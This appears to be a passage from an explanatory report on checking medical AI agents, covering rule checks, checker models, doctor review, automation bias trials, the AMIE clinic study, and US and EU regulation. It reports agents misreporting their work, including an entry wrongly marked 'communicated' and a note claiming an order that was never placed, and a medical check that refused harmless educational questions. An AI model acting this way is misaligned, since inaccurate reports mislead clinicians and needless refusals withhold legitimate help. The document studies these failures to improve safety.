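A rule check is ordinary software placed between the agent and the record system. When the agent proposes a drug, the software looks up the patient's allergies, current drugs and kidney function. It then passes the order on, or blocks it and returns the reason. The same order for the same patient gets the same result every time, so a rule can stop a systematic error as well as a random one. Rules could block methotrexate ordered daily instead of weekly, dabigatran for a patient with kidney failure, or a second blood thinner alongside apixaban.

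A rule can work only with the facts it receives, so a penicillin order will pass if the record lacks the patient's penicillin allergy. Developers also have to make the rule depend on the patient, since the same drug can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of 5,001 medication scenarios, was designed around this problem. Removing the patient's details hardly changed the accuracy of the tested models. A language model trained on medicine may therefore draw on detailed information about a drug without really checking it against the patient.

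In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested rules on MedAgentBench, the set of simulated record tasks. They examined 57 safety and security requirements, judged that code could enforce 34 of them, and built rules for 23. Without the rules, GPT-5 broke at least one of these requirements in 23.0% of tasks. With them it could break none, and its task success rose from 59% to 67%, probably because the error messages helped it correct its mistakes.

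A violation rate of zero doesn't mean the orders were safe, because it counts only violations of the 23 rules. Language models also wrote the requirements, without a medical expert. Ten enforceable requirements were not implemented because they needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug, though they are among the rules a prescribing agent needs most.

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2026 (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, wrote summaries and status updates into a simulated radiology system. In about half the cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

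| Checks before each entry | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a language model as checker | 13.2% |

The fall from using rules alone was small enough to be chance, but the fall from using both checks together was not. In one case, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a clot in the lung, and nobody had told the patient's doctors. The agent's draft marked a finding from the previous day's X-ray as "communicated", which could have suggested that the doctors already knew about the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because it cited the report from a different examination.

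That rule only had to compare two examinations. Neither check reliably detected when a genuine letter named the wrong side. The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the cases that had one, whether or not they then made a severe error, so most had seen the false statement and failed to recognise that it was false. Replacing the checker with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't reduce errors further in the two agents the team tried it with.

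With both checks in place, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were false alarms that stopped an entry with nothing wrong in it. This didn't measurably reduce task success, because the agents could revise an entry and try again. However, one agent met four unnecessary blocks on the same summary and never saved it. The extra attempts also increased the time per case from 25 to 30 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 348 to 481 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B, not counting the checker's own time.

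Checks can also be too broad. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several medical agents, with a check that compares a drug with the patient's condition before the system writes a document. Applying this check to every kind of task lowered the overall score in a 50-case test by 13.8 points, because the system refused to answer educational questions that merely mentioned a drug.

*MDIA* also cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, in which a model detected every medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9% of them. The model's most common failure was applying guidelines rigidly without considering the patient. These results are a reason to let a checking model flag an order but not rewrite it unsupervised.

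### Exact quotations from guidelines

Another check is to make the agent support each claim with an exact quotation from a guideline. Software can then reject any quotation that doesn't appear in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes.

Most models attached genuine quotations to over 90% of their claims, but the quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 had a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% fully supported. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the 12th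 week.

Much of the missing support was in guideline pages the model had already read. When another model searched those pages for better quotations, the share of supported claims for Claude Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. Without that search, a busy doctor would have had to find the support themselves. Asking the models to quote support for every point helped most of them somewhat.

A fully supported claim can still be wrong for the patient. The guideline may be out of date, or it may recommend a drug that this patient's kidneys can't clear. A quotation check also can't detect that the answer left out a necessary test. It is best at exposing invented sources and unsupported details, and its main drawback is the time someone needs to read the quotations.

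### Which measures suit an agent that places orders?

An agent that places orders needs checks that run before an order reaches the record system, so rules are a natural choice. Voting over complete runs is much less practical. In PhysicianBench, the set of specialist cases from Stanford, a run took 27 tool calls on average, so five runs would take about 135. The extra runs would also have to stop before placing orders, or the patient could end up with five requests for the same CT scan.

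Repeating only the risky decision would take less computation than repeating the whole run. For example, software could ask the model for the dose again, using the same record, and release the order only if both answers match. If the agent gives a wrong dose at random on one run in 50, the chance of two matching wrong doses is at most 0.04%, down from 2%, but about 4% of orders would have to wait. If the agent gives the same wrong dose every time, the answers will match and the order will go through, so the hospital would still need a dose limit.

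Blocking an order can itself be dangerous. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly, and an unnecessary block might do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent. Developers could set stricter rules for drugs that can safely wait, and send blocked orders for urgent drugs straight to a clinician instead of letting the agent retry.

Software can also compare the finished plan with the orders that the record system accepted. This should catch cases like the one where GPT-5.5 wrote an action in its note but never created the order. The end of a run is a good place for this check, since Eminovic and colleagues found that 55% of severe errors arose when the agent reported its task as complete.

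If the plan never mentions a necessary test, comparing it with the orders won't reveal the omission. A rule can require the test in a few well-defined situations, such as a repeat blood test after a low potassium result. In other situations, the best-supported measure is to have a second model review the plan, but Wu and colleagues tested reviewers only on written advice. An agent could still fail to order a test that the reviewer added to the plan.

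## Who checks the agent before its plan reaches a patient?

In most proposals, the final check on a diagnostic agent is a doctor, who can examine the patient and may notice things that never entered the record. But the doctor usually sees only the recommendation from one run. For the patient with a cough, fever and shortness of breath, the screen might show a diagnosis of pneumonia, two antibiotics and a fluent explanation. The doctor can check the doses against the patient's kidney function, but can't see whether another run would have looked for a clot in the lung. If the agent never ordered a scan for one, the plan has no entry for the doctor to question.

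A doctor who lists the possible causes before reading the agent's plan can compare the plan with that list, but making the list takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

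| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These are scores, not acceptance rates, but they allow a rough estimate. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, where it would be twice as large. Flawed advice would then have led the doctors to miss the correct leading diagnosis in about 29% of those cases, or 37% using the trial's adjusted figures. The rate was probably higher among doctors who read the advice, because consulting it was voluntary and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

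The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better without advice. Half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Such frequent errors might have made doctors more suspicious, in which case the trial would understate how much they trust a system that is nearly always right.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammogram experiment that came closer to that situation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

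| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were only categories, without the persuasive prose of a language model. According to the review, fluent writing plausibly makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

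Explanations of an AI's predictions may not help doctors much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% in an imaging study. Accuracy was 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. A treatment plan that draws on a long record and several guidelines is harder to check than a single scan.

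A case-specific warning seems to help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

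The result is encouraging, but Qazi and colleagues tested the benchmark score and the traffic light together, so the contribution of each is unknown. People had also inserted the errors, and another model may find it easier to spot a planted error than a mistake it would have made itself. Models from different companies share some mistakes, and a shared mistake could get a green light.

### How doctors respond to good advice

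Doctors can also fail by ignoring correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors, half of them with access to a language model, worked through up to six vignettes. Those with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most doctors would have improved their scores by copying its answers.

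Later trials, including the one in the revised NOHARM study, found somewhat larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites work suggesting that the benefit is greater when doctors are trained to use AI or use it in a collaborative workflow. Most of this evidence comes from answers to written cases, so it doesn't show whether patients' health improves.

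*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot's assessments in real clinics. The chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tested whether an automatic classifier could tell the notes of doctors whose patients had used PreA from those of other doctors. The classifier did little better than chance, and the two sets of notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatments. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

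The trials together suggest that a doctor's review can make a plan better or worse. The review's value depends on whether doctors change the wrong recommendations more often than the right ones, and an overall approval rate doesn't measure that.

### AMIE with real patients

Google has tested AMIE in a clinic under much closer supervision than a hospital could normally provide. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 completed the chat and 98 of those attended the appointment.

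A supervising doctor watched each patient's chat with AMIE live through screen sharing. The supervisor had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different doctor then saw the patient, and was meant to read the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses beforehand.

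No supervisor stopped a chat. The preprint records three occasions on which supervisors made remarks to the patient:

- One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency.
- One explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future.

The version published in *The Lancet* in October gives different figures. It reports one hallucination and five chats to which supervisors added clinical information, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Supervisors therefore corrected or added to as many as six chats, the figure given in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). A doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

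Zero stops in 100 chats is reassuring, but a true stop rate of up to about 3% could produce the same result. The clinic had also excluded patients who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint, so AMIE chatted with few of the patients most likely to trigger a stop. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

AMIE listed the final diagnosis first for 56% of patients and somewhere on its list for 90%, so a doctor who read only the first entry would often have been misled. AMIE's confidence rose during the chats but did not indicate whether its diagnosis was right. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that showing doctors the model's reasoning probably wouldn't improve their diagnoses.

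The second check, by the doctor at the appointment, was less dependable than the live supervision. Doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful 75% of the time and thought it may have changed what they did 57% of the time. The study doesn't show whether those changes were improvements.

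AMIE also wrote treatment plans, but the researchers stored them and never showed them to the patients or their doctors, so the study didn't test whether a doctor would catch a bad plan. It took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and was funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is more hopeful than this design can support. Doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better prepared and that rapport came more quickly, but only ten doctors were interviewed.

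Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without such close supervision. The supervision also occupied one doctor for the whole chat, in addition to the doctor who saw the patient.

Other systems are supervised less, or at a different point. At the French company Alan, a doctor has to rate each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes, but the patient may already have read a bad reply by then. In an earlier simulation, AMIE collected the patient's history and sent its diagnosis and plan only to a supervising doctor, who decided what to tell the patient. With this setup, a slow or distracted doctor delays the advice.

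### Would approving each order be a real check?

In the supplement to their paper, MIRA's developers, Kather and colleagues, suggest a similar safeguard for agents that place orders. Everything the agent drafts would stay pending until a doctor had reviewed it, edited it if necessary and clicked to approve it. They also suggest the reverse, with the agent checking a doctor's intended orders and flagging a wrong dose or a missing test. MIRA's trial tested neither arrangement, because the agent worked alone in a simulation.

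With pending orders, a doctor could catch a second blood thinner or a tenfold dose before it reached a pharmacist, and the record would show who had approved what. But most orders will be right, and a doctor who has approved hundreds of them without finding a mistake has little reason to read the next one closely.

The table uses invented figures to show how the agent's accuracy and the doctor's attention interact.

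| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts the doctor catches | Wrong orders approved per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 |
| 3% | 20% | 24 |
| 1% | 20% | 8 |
| 1% | None | 10 |

From the first row to the second, the agent makes fewer errors, but patients receive more wrong orders because the doctor's attention falls faster than the error rate. In the last two rows, the agent makes so few errors that patients are safer than in the first row even if the doctor catches none of them. The doctor's approval adds little there, though a hospital might still describe it as the main safeguard.

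A doctor's approval is least effective at catching omissions, which caused most of the severe errors in NOHARM. The doctor would have to notice that an order is missing from the queue while also checking the orders that are there. Kather and colleagues' second arrangement might work better here, because the doctor would write a plan before seeing the agent's additions.

A hospital could test how well doctors review the agent's plans by planting known errors, including the omission of a necessary test, among the drafts in a training copy of its record system. The share of planted errors that doctors catch would be much more informative than the share of drafts they approve.

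### What American and European rules require

In the US, whether an agent is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. An agent that reads a radiologist's written report might meet that condition, but one that interprets the scan itself would not.

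The exemption covers recommendations to professionals but not advice given directly to patients. An agent that carries out its own orders would also be hard to fit under it.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Its earlier guidance had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the revised guidance, the agency won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That could make it easier to sell a product that shows the doctor just one answer. The legal test is whether a doctor can review the reasoning, but the trials suggest that many doctors who can review it will still accept a wrong answer.

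None of this requires a company to test its software on the same case repeatedly. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers repeatability, but Shyr and colleagues describe it as recommending such measurements, not requiring them. The draft does not cover software that qualifies for the exemption.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. Manufacturers must also design the software to ensure "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The regulation doesn't specify how many times to run a case or how much disagreement between runs is acceptable, so the manufacturer and its assessor have to settle that.

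The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that need such an assessment. Developers must design these systems to perform consistently and to allow effective human oversight, and under the Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias in particular. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. As of December 2026, they don't yet bind manufacturers, and they don't prescribe a repeated-run test.

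### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has gone furthest in removing the doctor's approval. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor signing each renewal. Utah could allow this because its AI office can temporarily waive some state rules for companies that agree to conditions, but the waiver isn't FDA approval.

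The announced terms covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances, such as opioids. Renewing a prescription is easier than MIRA's tasks because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The system mainly has to detect changes in the patient, such as a new pregnancy or failing kidneys.

Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. If they found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Such a review covers only one run per patient, so it can't separate random errors from systematic ones. Running each case a few more times, without issuing the extra prescriptions, would help distinguish them with little extra effort.

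Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Those cases tested a different task from prescription renewal.

### Who is liable when a run goes wrong?

In the United States, a patient's lawyer will usually look first at the doctor who approved a harmful order. Malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, so "the agent recommended it" is a weak defence if the chart showed a penicillin allergy. The Federation of State Medical Boards likewise advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, or for installing an agent without adequate checks. The patient may also be able to sue the developer over a defective product, though courts have decided few cases about AI advice.

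The developer's contract with the hospital may require the doctor to verify every output. This puts much of the risk on the person who knows least about the agent's other runs. A careful doctor might reasonably approve a plausible plan that nine other runs would have contradicted, and the developer is better placed to know how often that happens.

When no doctor approves the order, that defence no longer applies and more of the responsibility falls on the company. Doctronic said it had taken out malpractice insurance covering its AI system.

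A random error is also hard to prove afterward. If the developer reruns the case and gets the right dose, a patient without the original log has little evidence that the agent recommended a wrong one. A systematic error is easier to prove because a rerun will usually reproduce it.

A new EU directive should make such claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for injuries from a defect even without negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Agents already on sale by then stay under the older rules, which left it unclear whether software counted as a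 product.
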